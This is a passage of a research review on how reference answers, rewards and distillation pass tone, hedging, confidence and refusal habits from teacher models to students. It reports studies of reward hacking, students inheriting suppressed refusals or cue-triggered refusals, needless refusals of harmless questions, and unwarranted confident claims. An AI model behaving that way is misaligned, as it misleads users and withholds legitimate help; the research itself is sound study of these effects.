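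BLEU can't have rewarded "Certainly!" for matching the references, since they almost never contain it. Chang and colleagues think that GRPO amplified a faint tendency from Qwen's original training. They don't explain how, but it could have happened because base models often stray from the request. Asked for four headlines about bio-energy, Qwen2.5-7B produced a Python exercise about baskets of fruit, with some Korean in the middle. An answer that begins with "Certainly!" is presumably more likely to do what the user wanted, and so to score well. GRPO reinforces the whole answer, so a habit can spread without earning any reward itself if it tends to occur in answers that score well.

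The new opener did not come from the references' author, though a developer who noticed it and knew only that the model had trained on someone's references would probably assume it did. The other habits that Chang and colleagues counted may not have come from the author either.

| Model | Training | Refusals | Answers with markdown | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 3.4% | 48.3% | 947 |
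| | BLEU | 2.3% | 71.2% | 686 |
| | Reward model | 4.3% | 90.8% | 554 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SFT | 1.5% | 57.8% | 1,260 |
| | BLEU | 0.6% | 70.9% | 922 |
| | Reward model | 3.7% | 84.9% | 701 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 3.3% | 42.4% | 675 |
| | BLEU | 2.5% | 62.1% | 578 |
| | Reward model | 2.4% | 90.9% | 764 |

The SFT and BLEU models had the same references, yet the BLEU models used markdown (such as headings and bold type) 13 to 23 points more often. At least some of the increase probably has nothing to do with the reference authors' own use of markdown, which a reward for closeness to the references might exaggerate. Training with the reward model, which never compared an answer with a reference, produced the most markdown of all.

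By contrast, the BLEU models refused less often than the SFT models in all three cases. This fits the earlier calculation that a reward can erase a rare habit that fine-tuning would preserve. The support is weak, because the differences are around one percentage point, the benchmarks contain mostly ordinary requests, and the count relies on stock phrases such as "As an AI", which can also open a helpful answer. Chang and colleagues also don't report how often the references refuse.

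The measure of similarity also influences style. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) describes 3B models trained with GRPO on ROUGE-L, on BERTScore and on PrefBERT, which also scores an answer against a reference. The PrefBERT model used markdown in 81% of its answers, more than either of the others. The ROUGE-L and BERTScore models' answers tended to be generic and were sometimes repetitive, and human raters found them only about 3% more successful than the untrained model's. So a developer could get quite different styles by changing the similarity measure, even if the same author wrote the references.

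*EVA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these issues by keeping the reference answers short. It uses ROUGE to reward a video-watching model on open-ended questions. A teacher model, instructed to be concise, wrote many of the reference answers. The paper reports only accuracy.

### Judges that see a reference

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways for a judge model to use a reference when choosing between two answers. GPT-4o wrote most of the references, and 11 less capable models acted as judges on five datasets where people had already chosen the better answer. When the prompt told the judges to match meaning and style and pick the answer closer to the reference, they agreed with the human choice 77.7% of the time. When it asked which answer followed the instruction better and offered the reference as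 an example of success, they agreed 79.1% of the time. With the team's best prompt without a reference, they agreed 73.7% of the time.

Resemblance to a strong author is thus a good proxy for quality, which helps explain why rewarding closeness to the author's answers works at all. It also means that developers can't learn much from a judge's accuracy on such datasets about whether it rewards the author's style. A judge told to match style and one told to find the better answer differed in accuracy by only 1.4 points.

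The author's taste also influences judgments made with the second prompt, which tells the judge to consider how closely an answer matches the reference and to discourage content that goes beyond it. An answer that warns about side effects may therefore lose because the author left such a warning out of the reference.

Shi and colleagues then trained models with the second prompt. DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for 60,000 prompts, and they first fine-tuned the model on these references. The model then sampled five answers to each prompt and judged every pair itself with the reference in view, and they trained it with DPO on the best and worst answers. They repeated the procedure for Llama-3-8B with GPT-4o-mini writing the references. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare a model's answers with GPT-4's.

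| Llama-3-8B after | DeepSeek-V3: AlpacaEval | DeepSeek-V3: Arena-Hard | GPT-4o-mini: AlpacaEval | GPT-4o-mini: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 28.7 | 40.7 |
| + DPO, judge without reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 42.6 | 41.7 |
| + DPO, judge with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 44.4 | 58.3 |

Showing the judge a reference helped, whichever of the two authors wrote it. Choosing the DPO pairs by plain similarity to DeepSeek's references worked worse than using a judge that saw no reference. ROUGE gave 56.4 and 52.1, and BERTScore gave 58.8 and 53.0. Shi and colleagues didn't train a model with the prompt that asks for the more similar answer, which would have been the more revealing test here.

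Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4o-mini as the reference author lowered the final model's score by nearly 29 points on AlpacaEval but by less than half a point on Arena-Hard. If GPT-4o-mini's references had only made the model less capable, both scores should have clearly fallen. The benchmarks use different prompts and judges, and AlpacaEval's judge may favor DeepSeek's style. About 25 of the 29 points were already missing after fine-tuning, so most of the author's influence on AlpacaEval came through imitation, before training on the judge's rewards began.

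Some rewards use a reference without rewarding closeness to it. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an answer 1 if a judge thinks it beats the reference, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. *Echo-N1* (2025) does something similar for empathetic conversation, where comparing answers with a fixed reference delayed reward hacking (gaming the score) from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. The reference's author sets the standard an answer has to beat, but the judge's taste determines what counts as beating it, so a model could score perfectly while sounding nothing like the author.

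### Rewarding a company's manner

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the transfer of tone. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B with GRPO to answer customers' questions about a bank's referral programme, using 4,270 past conversations and the human operators' replies.

One of the rewards they tried was for manner. They sorted the conversations into 15 scenarios and gave each a template, with an ideal reply and the expected order of its parts. They left amounts and deadlines blank so that the judge wouldn't lower the score of an answer whose facts differed. The judge scored how well an answer matched the template's order, level of detail and tone. Other parts of the reward covered factual support, the company's rules and whether the answer met the customer's need.

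The reward seems to have worked as intended. On new conversations, GPT-5.5 judged the resulting model closer to the templates than the team's final model in 74.2% of comparisons, ignoring ties. On a separate scale from 0 to 1, the resulting model scored 0.494 and the final model 0.389. But the final model's reward differed in several ways, including a penalty for excessive elaboration, so that model may have moved away from the templates while the other moved towards them. The scores also combine tone with content and structure, so although they are good evidence that rewarding an author's manner visibly changes a model, they give little indication of how much of the change is in tone.

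The model that sounded more like the operators was no more useful than the final model. In a live trial, it closed 78.6% of conversations without a human, against 84.4% for the final model. It also made more mistakes. The table shows how often a judge flagged the text answers for unsupported claims, distorted evidence or broken rules, and how often the model's response met the customer's need.

| Reward | Flagged answers | Need met |
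|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 68.6% | 89.0% |
| Repeating all the operator's claims | 82.4% | 89.4% |
| Repeating only the claims the team could verify | 76.7% | 86.8% |
| Factual support alone | 24.8% | 61.8% |
| Manner, with support, rules and need | 23.5% | 72.4% |
| Final reward | 8.6% | 71.5% |

Rewarding the model for repeating the operators' claims made an already unreliable model worse. The operators could check records that the model couldn't see, and only about three quarters of their claims had full support in the sources available to it. An operator who promises a bonus by Thursday has presumably checked, but a model that learns to make the same sort of promise sounds just as confident without having the evidence. A closeness reward can therefore make a model less cautious even when the reference answers are honest and correct.

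The team also tested whether habits from fine-tuning survive later reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Qwen on GPT-5.5's handling of support conversations, and the resulting model gave a text answer in 60.2% of cases. In the rest it asked a question, handed over to a human or left the conversation. Further training with the final reward raised the share of text answers to 77.0%, but the original Qwen model reached 88.9% when trained with the same reward. Stoianov and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning passed on some of GPT-5.5's preferences about when to answer, and that GRPO only partly undid them.

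Their own figures suggest that much of that reluctance came instead from how they filtered the training data. Before fine-tuning, they removed GPT-5.5's flawed text answers but kept its handovers and exits. Without this filter, the fine-tuned model answered in text 70.5% of the time, almost the same as GPT-5.5 (70.9%) and not far from Qwen before any training (72.3%).

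## Do tone and hedging transfer?

Most of the evidence on tone comes from supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers, where the student quickly picks up the teacher's tone. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether a cheap copy of ChatGPT could match the original, as many hoped at the time. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two LLaMA models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT data, much of it from conversations users had posted online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitators' answers at least as good as ChatGPT's.

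After imitation training, the 13B model's score on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, fell from 20 to 15 and the 7B model's fell from 17 to 10, while ChatGPT scored 31. But the models' answers resembled ChatGPT's more closely than before. The last column of the table compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, so it shows roughly the closest resemblance an imitator could achieve.

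| Compared with a ChatGPT answer | LLaMA before training | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Another ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Has a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in single words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

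The imitators had fully picked up the authoritative tone after 20 million tokens, when they still used only about half of the lists they should have. But ChatGPT was the only author in the experiment, and fine-tuning on any competent assistant's answers might have produced the same tone, because LLaMA barely answers questions before fine-tuning. The figures for lists and length are better evidence of copying because they match ChatGPT prompt by prompt, though some prompts call for a list no matter who answers them.

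Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation teaches style and not ability, but in one exception among their own results, training on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers generated by ChatGPT raised the 13B model's score from 20 to 27. Since then, distillation has become much better at passing on abilities. An 8B Qwen model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 solves 62.8% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, according to *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026). This is partly because the Qwen base model is far stronger than LLaMA was.

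Students can also copy a way of working. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a 32B coding agent fine-tuned on records of Claude fixing software. The student used every type of action that Claude used. It isn't clear that copying Claude's way of working helped, because the student's successful attempts shared 20.4% of Claude's patterns of tool use and its failed attempts shared 19.3%. So the 2023 conclusion no longer holds as a general rule, but the warning about evaluation still does, because people who judge a student by its manner can badly overrate what it knows.

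### Where do models get their favourite words?

*Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that students also reproduce the sequences of parts of speech their teachers tend to use. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports the same on prompts the students hadn't trained on.

Single words reveal less about an author because so many models overuse the same ones. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to pick any word, and 46% of the answers were "serendipity". When the request was to name a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak". In *Antislop* (2025), "flickered" is among the 120 most overused words for 66 of the 67 models covered, so a student that overuses it could have learned it from almost any teacher.

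Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, trace such words to human feedback, in which annotators compare answers and the model trains on their choices. They had the versions of Llama 3.2 from before and after post-training continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts. Post-training raised the frequency of "nuanced" from 0.6 to 51.4 per million words. They then showed people pairs of abstracts that were equal in length and similar in content but differed in how many of these words they contained. 90% of the participants came from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to resemble the people who usually do such work. Participants chose the abstract with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

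Even a preference that slight could matter, since training can exaggerate it over many comparisons. But it doesn't explain the most extreme case. When the wordier abstract in a pair contained "nuanced", participants chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word had begun to stand out.

Comparing Llama before and after post-training does not isolate the effect of human feedback, because post-training also includes fine-tuning on written answers. Juzek and Ward assume that this fine-tuning contributes nothing to word overuse. Parikh's results suggest that convergence on common word choices comes more from fine-tuning. In three families of models with public intermediate versions, supervised fine-tuning moved one-word answers furthest towards the common choices, and later stages changed little. If overused words in longer texts behave the same way, people who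 write reference answers spread them more than annotators who compare answers do.

Some habits seem to come from neither fine-tuning nor DPO. *Not X, but When* (2026) counts uses of the Mandarin equivalent of "not X but Y". Commercial models used it 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 for human writers. The rate was 0 to 1.4 in twelve open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which were at various stages of training and included some that had been through both fine-tuning and DPO. The commercial models may have the habit because of unpublished training data or methods, or simply because they are larger and newer.

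### Did "delve" come from Nigeria?

The best-known claim about an author's influence is that ChatGPT picked up the word "delve" from its annotators. Juzek and Ward (2024) found in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* that "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million words in medical abstracts in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. The journalist Alex Hern's explanation in *The Guardian*, which Willison (2024) summarised on his blog, is that companies such as OpenAI hire annotators in countries like Nigeria, where formal English has a slightly different vocabulary. This explanation is right only if Nigerians use "delve" unusually often and the annotators passed the habit on.

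The first part has little support. Juzek and Ward checked the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words for most national varieties, and found no variety in which the words ChatGPT overuses were especially common. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, searched a much larger collection of online news. "Delve into" was most frequent in places such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and neither Nigeria nor Ghana ranked highest. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, did find "delve" about four times as often in a Nigerian corpus as in an American one, but the Nigerian figure is based on five occurrences.

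Chooi also looked for evidence that Nigerian annotators had passed the word "delve" on to models. Scale AI, a company that supplies annotators, closed its platform in Nigeria between the releases of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. If the annotators had spread the word, Llama 2's chat model should use it more. It used "delve" 7 times in about 224,000 word pairs, and Llama 3.1's used it 12 times in about 244,000. These counts are tiny, but the difference is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Chooi instead emphasises the increase over each base model, which was larger for Llama 2 (eightfold against sixfold), but Llama 2's base model had used the word once and Llama 3.1's twice.

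The more general idea that annotators' English affects a model's style is still plausible. Chooi compared the frequencies of all word pairs and found that post-training moved Llama 2 towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 away from it. Llama 2 avoided contractions, as formal Nigerian English does. However, the Nigerian texts were all written, while the American corpus includes speech, so the comparison may have measured formality. For example, "do you" and "I was" were among the pairs typical of both the American texts and Llama 3.1. Meta may also have changed its fine-tuning data between the two releases. Chooi has no direct evidence that Nigerians worked on Llama 2 and infers it from Meta's links with Scale AI.

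### How annotators treat doubt

Hedging is wording that expresses uncertainty, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure". Calibration is how well stated confidence matches accuracy. When a calibrated model says it is 80% sure, it is right about 80% of the time. Either can occur without the other. For example, a model that adds "probably" to every sentence hedges constantly but doesn't help the reader decide which sentences to check.

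Annotators tend to mark hedging down. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined several public sets of human comparisons in *Relying on the Unreliable*. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected answers and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%), so annotators preferred plain statements to both.

The gap in the data is only half a percentage point, but a reward model trained on these comparisons had a much stronger bias. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities and replies with different openings. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. In a separate experiment, 25 Americans relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that claimed certainty. A model that learns to drop its hedges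 therefore sounds confident even if it doesn't say it is certain.

Zhou and colleagues also compared three versions of GPT-3. The base model and the fine-tuned one expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the version trained on human feedback expressed certainty more often. This suggests that the people who compared answers did more to suppress hedging than the people who wrote them. A developer who uses the highest-rated answers as references would pass the same bias against hedging to the model trained to imitate them.

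One reason for the bias may be that confident errors are harder to spot. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to answer either assertively or cautiously, then hid the instruction from the annotators. The researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves to estimate the true number of errors. Annotators missed more factual errors in the assertive answers, and they thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, when they contained fewer.

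Across all the answers, assertiveness correlated with quality ratings at 0.68. The correlation alone doesn't establish which caused which, since good answers may simply sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, trained on a large amount of human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. They call this evidence preliminary, and with so few models, the result could reflect some other difference in Llama 2's training.

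### Confidence without the knowledge

A student model that copies its teacher's confident wording can mislead readers if it is less accurate than the teacher. Suppose the teacher answers 90% of a set of questions correctly, the student answers 60% correctly, and both begin every answer with "certainly". A reader who has learned from the teacher that "certainly" means about 90% accuracy will expect 10 errors in 100 answers from the student, but will get 40.

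The Brier score puts a number on the damage. It is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. If "certainly" means 0.9, the teacher scores

0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.09

and the student scores

0.6 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.33

If the student instead said it was 60% sure, its score would improve to 0.24 without a single extra correct answer.

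Rewarding closeness to the reference does not train the student to make that change. For example, the correct reference answer for Palau might be "Certainly, the capital is Ngerulmud", with single-word F1 as the reward.

| Student's answer | Correct? | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly, the capital is Ngerulmud | Yes | 1.0 |
| Perhaps the capital is Ngerulmud | Yes | 0.8 |
| Certainly, the capital is Koror | No | 0.8 |
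| Perhaps the capital is Koror | No | 0.6 |

Saying "certainly" adds 0.2 to the student's score whether the student is right or wrong, so even a student that is nearly always wrong scores higher by saying it. As in the migraine example, the wrong tone lowers the score exactly as much as the wrong fact does.

A teacher that hedges sensibly only partly solves the problem. Suppose it writes "certainly" on 80 questions and gets 76 right, and writes "perhaps" on the other 20 and gets 14 right. A student that hedges on the same questions might get 50 of the 80 and 10 of the 20. It would then be right 62.5% of the time when it writes "certainly", compared with 95% for the teacher, and 50% of the time when it writes "perhaps", compared with 70%. The student hedges on the questions its teacher found hard, which may not be the ones it finds hard itself.

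*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports that a model trained on Classical Chinese texts expressed uncertainty more often on familiar kinds of question (8.3%) than on unfamiliar ones (3.5%). In those texts, ministers profess ignorance out of etiquette before giving a detailed answer, and the model had learned this convention. The result is only suggestive, because it comes from successive snapshots of one training run and the model learned from ordinary text rather than reference answers.

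*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) provides the most direct test of whether confidence transfers. Three student models started from the same model and trained on answers from the same source, with only the confidence scores attached to those answers differing. The first student's scores were the source model's own statements of confidence, the second's were based on how often the source model's repeated attempts agreed, and the third's came from a probe, a small classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether the model is right. Each student learned the kind of confidence it was given, even outside the subjects it had trained on. The student trained on the source model's own statements reproduced that model's overconfidence almost exactly.

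Logit distillation can pass on overconfidence too. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), the teacher's average confidence was 74.5% and its accuracy was 44.7%. Its student had 48% confidence and 26.6% accuracy, so it was still overconfident by 21 points. Another student, trained on better-calibrated probabilities from a probe, had 35.5% confidence and 29.4% accuracy.

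The mismatch can arise even when teacher and student are the same model. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the student with extra information, such as a worked solution. Let μ(x) be the student's chance of answering question x correctly, and μ_T(x, z) the teacher's chance when it also has the information z. If z helps on average, then

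E[μ_T(x, z) − μ(x)] > 0

and a student that copies even a perfectly calibrated teacher will be too confident. It is in the same position as the customer-support model that imitated operators who could see records it couldn't.

In all eight combinations of model, task and training method that Zhang, Peng and colleagues report, distillation made the model more confident but less overconfident, because its accuracy rose more than its confidence. This result is less bleak than the paper's title suggests. On science questions, for example, one form of this training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 31.0% to 49.1% and its average stated confidence from 89.7% to 97.2%. Most of the overconfidence was there before distillation, which did not remove it.

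A student's tone can also be a poor guide to its accuracy. Gani and colleagues scored how decisive each step of a model's written reasoning sounded, from 0 to 1. The tone of DeepSeek-R1's 8B student varied only weakly with difficulty. On AIME, it scored 0.83 for decisiveness and got 62.8% of the answers right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, it scored 0.68 and got 6.3% right. A reader following its reasoning on the harder questions would get little warning that the answer was probably wrong, although decisiveness in the reasoning isn't the same as stated confidence in the final answer.

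*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the transfer of calibration as largely untested for agents that take many steps. There is reason to expect it to transfer poorly, since a student's early mistakes can lead it into situations its teacher never faced, where the teacher's confidence is no guide.

Developers can replace the teacher's confidence instead of copying it. Zhang, Peng and colleagues had the student attempt each question several times and wrote its actual success rate into the training answer, leaving the teacher's reasoning unchanged. In the science example, Qwen3-8B went from 48 points overconfident to 12 points underconfident, and with a different form of distillation its confidence came within about 3 points of its true accuracy. In the main experiments, measuring the success rate required a program that could tell right answers from wrong ones, and developers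 often use closeness rewards because they don't have one.

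## Do refusals transfer?

A model may refuse an openly harmful request, such as one for help with fraud. It may also refuse a harmless request that sounds dangerous, or avoid a political topic that its developer finds awkward. Authors differ in all these habits, and a student could copy one without the others, so a single refusal rate isn't very informative.

Refusals are also harder to study than tone. An author's tone is present in almost every answer, but refusals appear only on certain prompts, and a set of reference answers may contain none. Many students are chat models that already refuse some requests before this training. If such a student refuses less afterward, it may have copied a permissive author, or the training may just have weakened its existing tendency to refuse.

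The evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning and logit distillation. A closeness reward could give different results because, as the earlier calculation showed, it can make a model always refuse where the author only sometimes did, or never refuse at all.

### Refusing only on cue

Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers to refuse whenever a certain cue appeared in the prompt and to answer normally otherwise. The teachers then answered 3,000 ordinary questions without the cue. Some students trained on the text of these answers, and others on the teacher's probabilities for every token in them. The table shows how often each student refused when the cue was present.

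| Student | Before training | Trained on text | Trained on token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |
| Average | 0.75% | 1.12% | 57.5% |

With the cue that transferred best, the teachers refused at least 99% of the time. Students trained on the teachers' probabilities picked up more than half of this habit, while students trained on their text picked up almost none. Across all four cues tested, students trained on probabilities refused 31.03% of the time on average, compared with 1.31% for students trained on text. Most conditions had only one training run, but the gap between the two methods appears in every student.

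The text carried so little because the teachers answered ordinary questions normally. Suppose a teacher has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening an ordinary answer with "Sorry". Its 3,000 written answers would include about three refusals, too few to teach the student much. In logit distillation, the student trains to match the probability of "Sorry" on all 3,000 prompts, including how it varies between them, so it can learn something about when the teacher refuses without seeing a refusal. Mansurov and colleagues give a similar explanation, though they didn't test it directly.

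A student can also learn a conditional habit from text if the text includes examples of the condition. In *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), the teacher refused the 5% of training prompts that contained a cue. A small Qwen student trained on the teacher's text refused 62% of new prompts that contained the cue. When it was also trained on the teacher's probabilities, it refused 95%.

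Sumit and colleagues also trained students without a teacher, using the same refusals on the same 5% of prompts but answers written by people for the other 95%. The Qwen student then refused only about 10% of the time, so whether it learned the refusals depended on who had written the ordinary answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a model can fit another model's prose more easily than a person's, which leaves it more capacity to learn the few refusals. Without a teacher, the Llama and Gemma students still refused 87–93% of the time in the condition where the cue was easiest to learn. A developer who saw only the finished student could easily blame the teacher for a habit that came from a few training examples.

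When none of the training prompts contained the cue, Sumit and colleagues' students were no more likely to refuse with the cue than with other meaningless strings, even if they had trained on the teacher's probabilities. But Sumit and colleagues counted a refusal only if it opened with the teacher's exact sentence. Mansurov and colleagues' students refused in their own words, some by claiming not to understand the question and others by treating a harmless task as sensitive, and all scored 0% on a similarly strict measure. So the two experiments may not conflict over whether the habit of refusing transfers, and a search for the author's stock refusal could miss a student that has inherited the habit.

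The students didn't reliably copy the limits of the habit either. In one condition, Llama teachers refused 71% of prompts containing the wrong string, while their students refused only 6%. In another, Gemma teachers refused 14% and their students 26%. If real refusals behave the same way, a student that learns from a few refusals about explosives could refuse chemistry homework questions that its author would have answered.

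### Losing a habit without copying anyone

Refusing harmful requests is also a conditional habit, but a chat model usually has it already. Fine-tuning can weaken it even when the new data has nothing to do with safety. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that when developers fine-tune a model on harmless data without refusals, unsafe answers typically become much more common, sometimes peaking after as few as 100 examples. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) describes the same problem in models fine-tuned for a particular field. This can happen even if the person who writes the new data isn't permissive. For example, an extremely cautious tax lawyer's reference answers could make a model less likely to refuse to help with a burglary.

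To distinguish this loss from transfer, a developer needs to train a second copy of the student as a control, using the same prompts but answers by an author who still refuses harmful requests. If training itself makes the student refuse less, both copies will refuse less than before. The author can account only for the difference between the copies.

*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with two chat models. Each model answered the same harmless prompts twice, once normally and once while the researchers suppressed its tendency to refuse. They then trained one copy of the original model on each set of answers and gave every model 100 harmful prompts. The table shows the share of these prompts that led to an unsafe answer when the suppression was strongest.

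| Model | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1% | 4% |
| Student trained on its normal answers | 2% | 6% |
| Teacher with refusals suppressed | 97% | 92% |
| Student trained on that teacher's answers | 33% | 60% |

For Qwen, training alone accounts for 2 points of the rise, and the change of author accounts for another 54. König and colleagues divide the author's effect by the change in the teacher:

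transfer ratio = (60 − 6) / (92 − 4) = 0.61

The same calculation gives 0.32 for Llama, but the ratio isn't constant. With weaker suppression, the Llama teacher gave unsafe answers to 45% of the prompts and its student to only 5%, so a student can keep its refusals even when its teacher has lost many of its own.

The control students probably lost so little because they trained on their own model's answers, which hardly required them to change. A student trained on another author's answers may well lose more. The author's effect is also less certain than it looks from the ratio. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama teacher's outputs in the safety test were garbled. The researchers filtered out failed answers before training, but subtler damage could have remained. They didn't train students on answers from a teacher altered in some unrelated way, a comparison that would have shown how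 much of the effect comes from damaged text.

A lack of refusals passed through ordinary text, but refusing on cue did not. One likely reason is that suppressing refusals changed the teacher's behaviour on every prompt, while training it to refuse on cue left its ordinary answers almost unchanged.

### Refusals in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained six smaller models on answers from R1, its reasoning model, and released them. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared four of these models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families.

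| Measure | Instruction-tuned | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests handled safely | 80% | 20% |
| Harmless ethics questions refused | 0.52% | 32.00% |
| Questions about events after training refused | 24.52% | 8.15% |
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions (0–100) | 17.72 | 20.28 |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.91% | 10.50% |
| Personal details leaked after examples of refusing | 22.36% | 5.12% |
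| Personal details leaked after examples of leaking | 96.53% | 49.70% |

The distilled models were worse at refusing harmful requests and much more likely to refuse harmless ones. Because the two refusal rates moved in opposite directions, this suggests the models did not simply copy R1's general level of caution. They also protected personal details better, so they did not become less safe in every respect.

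Some of the averages combine very different results. Toxicity rose by more than 11 points in the 1.5B Qwen and 8B Llama models, but fell by nearly 17 in the 7B Qwen model. The instruction-tuned average also includes a 4B model with no distilled counterpart. Without that model, the average is 20.01, so overall toxicity hardly changed. Most of the increase in stereotypes came from the 1.5B model, which went from 16% to 39%, while the other three changed by at most one point.

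The rise in needless refusals is more consistent, ranging from 16 to 50 points across all four distilled models. But some of these "refusals" may be failures to follow the format, since the models had to answer with exactly "wrong" or "not wrong". A different 1.5B model in the same paper, fine-tuned on written reasoning, supposedly refused every question, but none once the prompt included five worked examples. That looks more like confusion about the task than caution. The distilled models refused even more often with the examples, so their problem may have another cause.

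The fall in safety from 80% to 20% doesn't show that R1 passed on a permissive attitude, or even that the students lost refusals they once had. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* that the 8B distilled model started from the base version of Llama 3.1. Kini and colleagues compared it with the instruction-tuned version, which had gone through Meta's chat training. The distilled model may never have learned the refusals it seems to have lost. To measure R1's own effect, someone would have to train the same base model on the same prompts with another author's answers.

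### Avoiding politically sensitive topics

Chinese models' habit of avoiding certain political topics is more distinctive, and so easier to trace to an author. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that differed only in where the events took place. The Chinese models refused more often when the setting was China than when it was another country or a fictional place, a difference that general caution wouldn't produce.

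A chatbot may avoid a topic because of the model's training or because of the service around it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes what DeepSeek trained into R1 from the filters in its official app, which can interrupt or overwrite an answer. Someone who downloads R1 and runs it privately gets only the trained-in avoidance. But a developer who collected reference answers through the app could end up training a student model on the filters' output too.

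The six distilled models seem to have inherited very little of R1's avoidance. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 avoided but three models from other developers did not treat as unsafe. R1 openly refused only 2.7% of these prompts. For the rest, it gave a stock answer favourable to China. Counting both refusals and stock answers, the distilled models avoided between 0.15% and 0.30% of the same prompts. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless cites this work as evidence that the avoidance transfers to distilled models.

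The most likely explanation is that the training data contained few refusals. DeepSeek trained the students on about 800,000 of R1's answers, mostly about logic, reasoning and code. A few of those answers may have been avoidant. When asked about Tiananmen Square, one distilled model identified itself as DeepSeek-R1 and then gave R1's standard refusal.

Naseh and colleagues then tested how many examples were needed to pass on this avoidance. They added R1's avoidant answers about Taiwan to 1,000 reasoning examples and fine-tuned a 7B Qwen chat model on the combined set. With 30 such answers, the model avoided 95.5% of 200 new questions about Taiwan. With ten it avoided 82%, and with ten copies of a single stock refusal it avoided 98.5%. So an author can pass on a habit of avoiding a topic even when it appears in only a tiny share of the reference answers, especially if the wording is always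 the same.

As the researchers added more avoidant answers, the model also avoided more questions about sensitive Chinese topics other than Taiwan, and it more often answered science questions without reasoning first. Its scores on maths and science benchmarks barely fell, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have missed these changes.

Qwen isn't an ideal student for this test, because it comes from a Chinese developer and may already have similar habits. In Zhong's experiment, a Qwen model fine-tuned on Claude's answers still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China. A student from a developer outside China gives clearer evidence, because if it starts avoiding a topic it used to discuss, the loss of an old habit can't explain the change.

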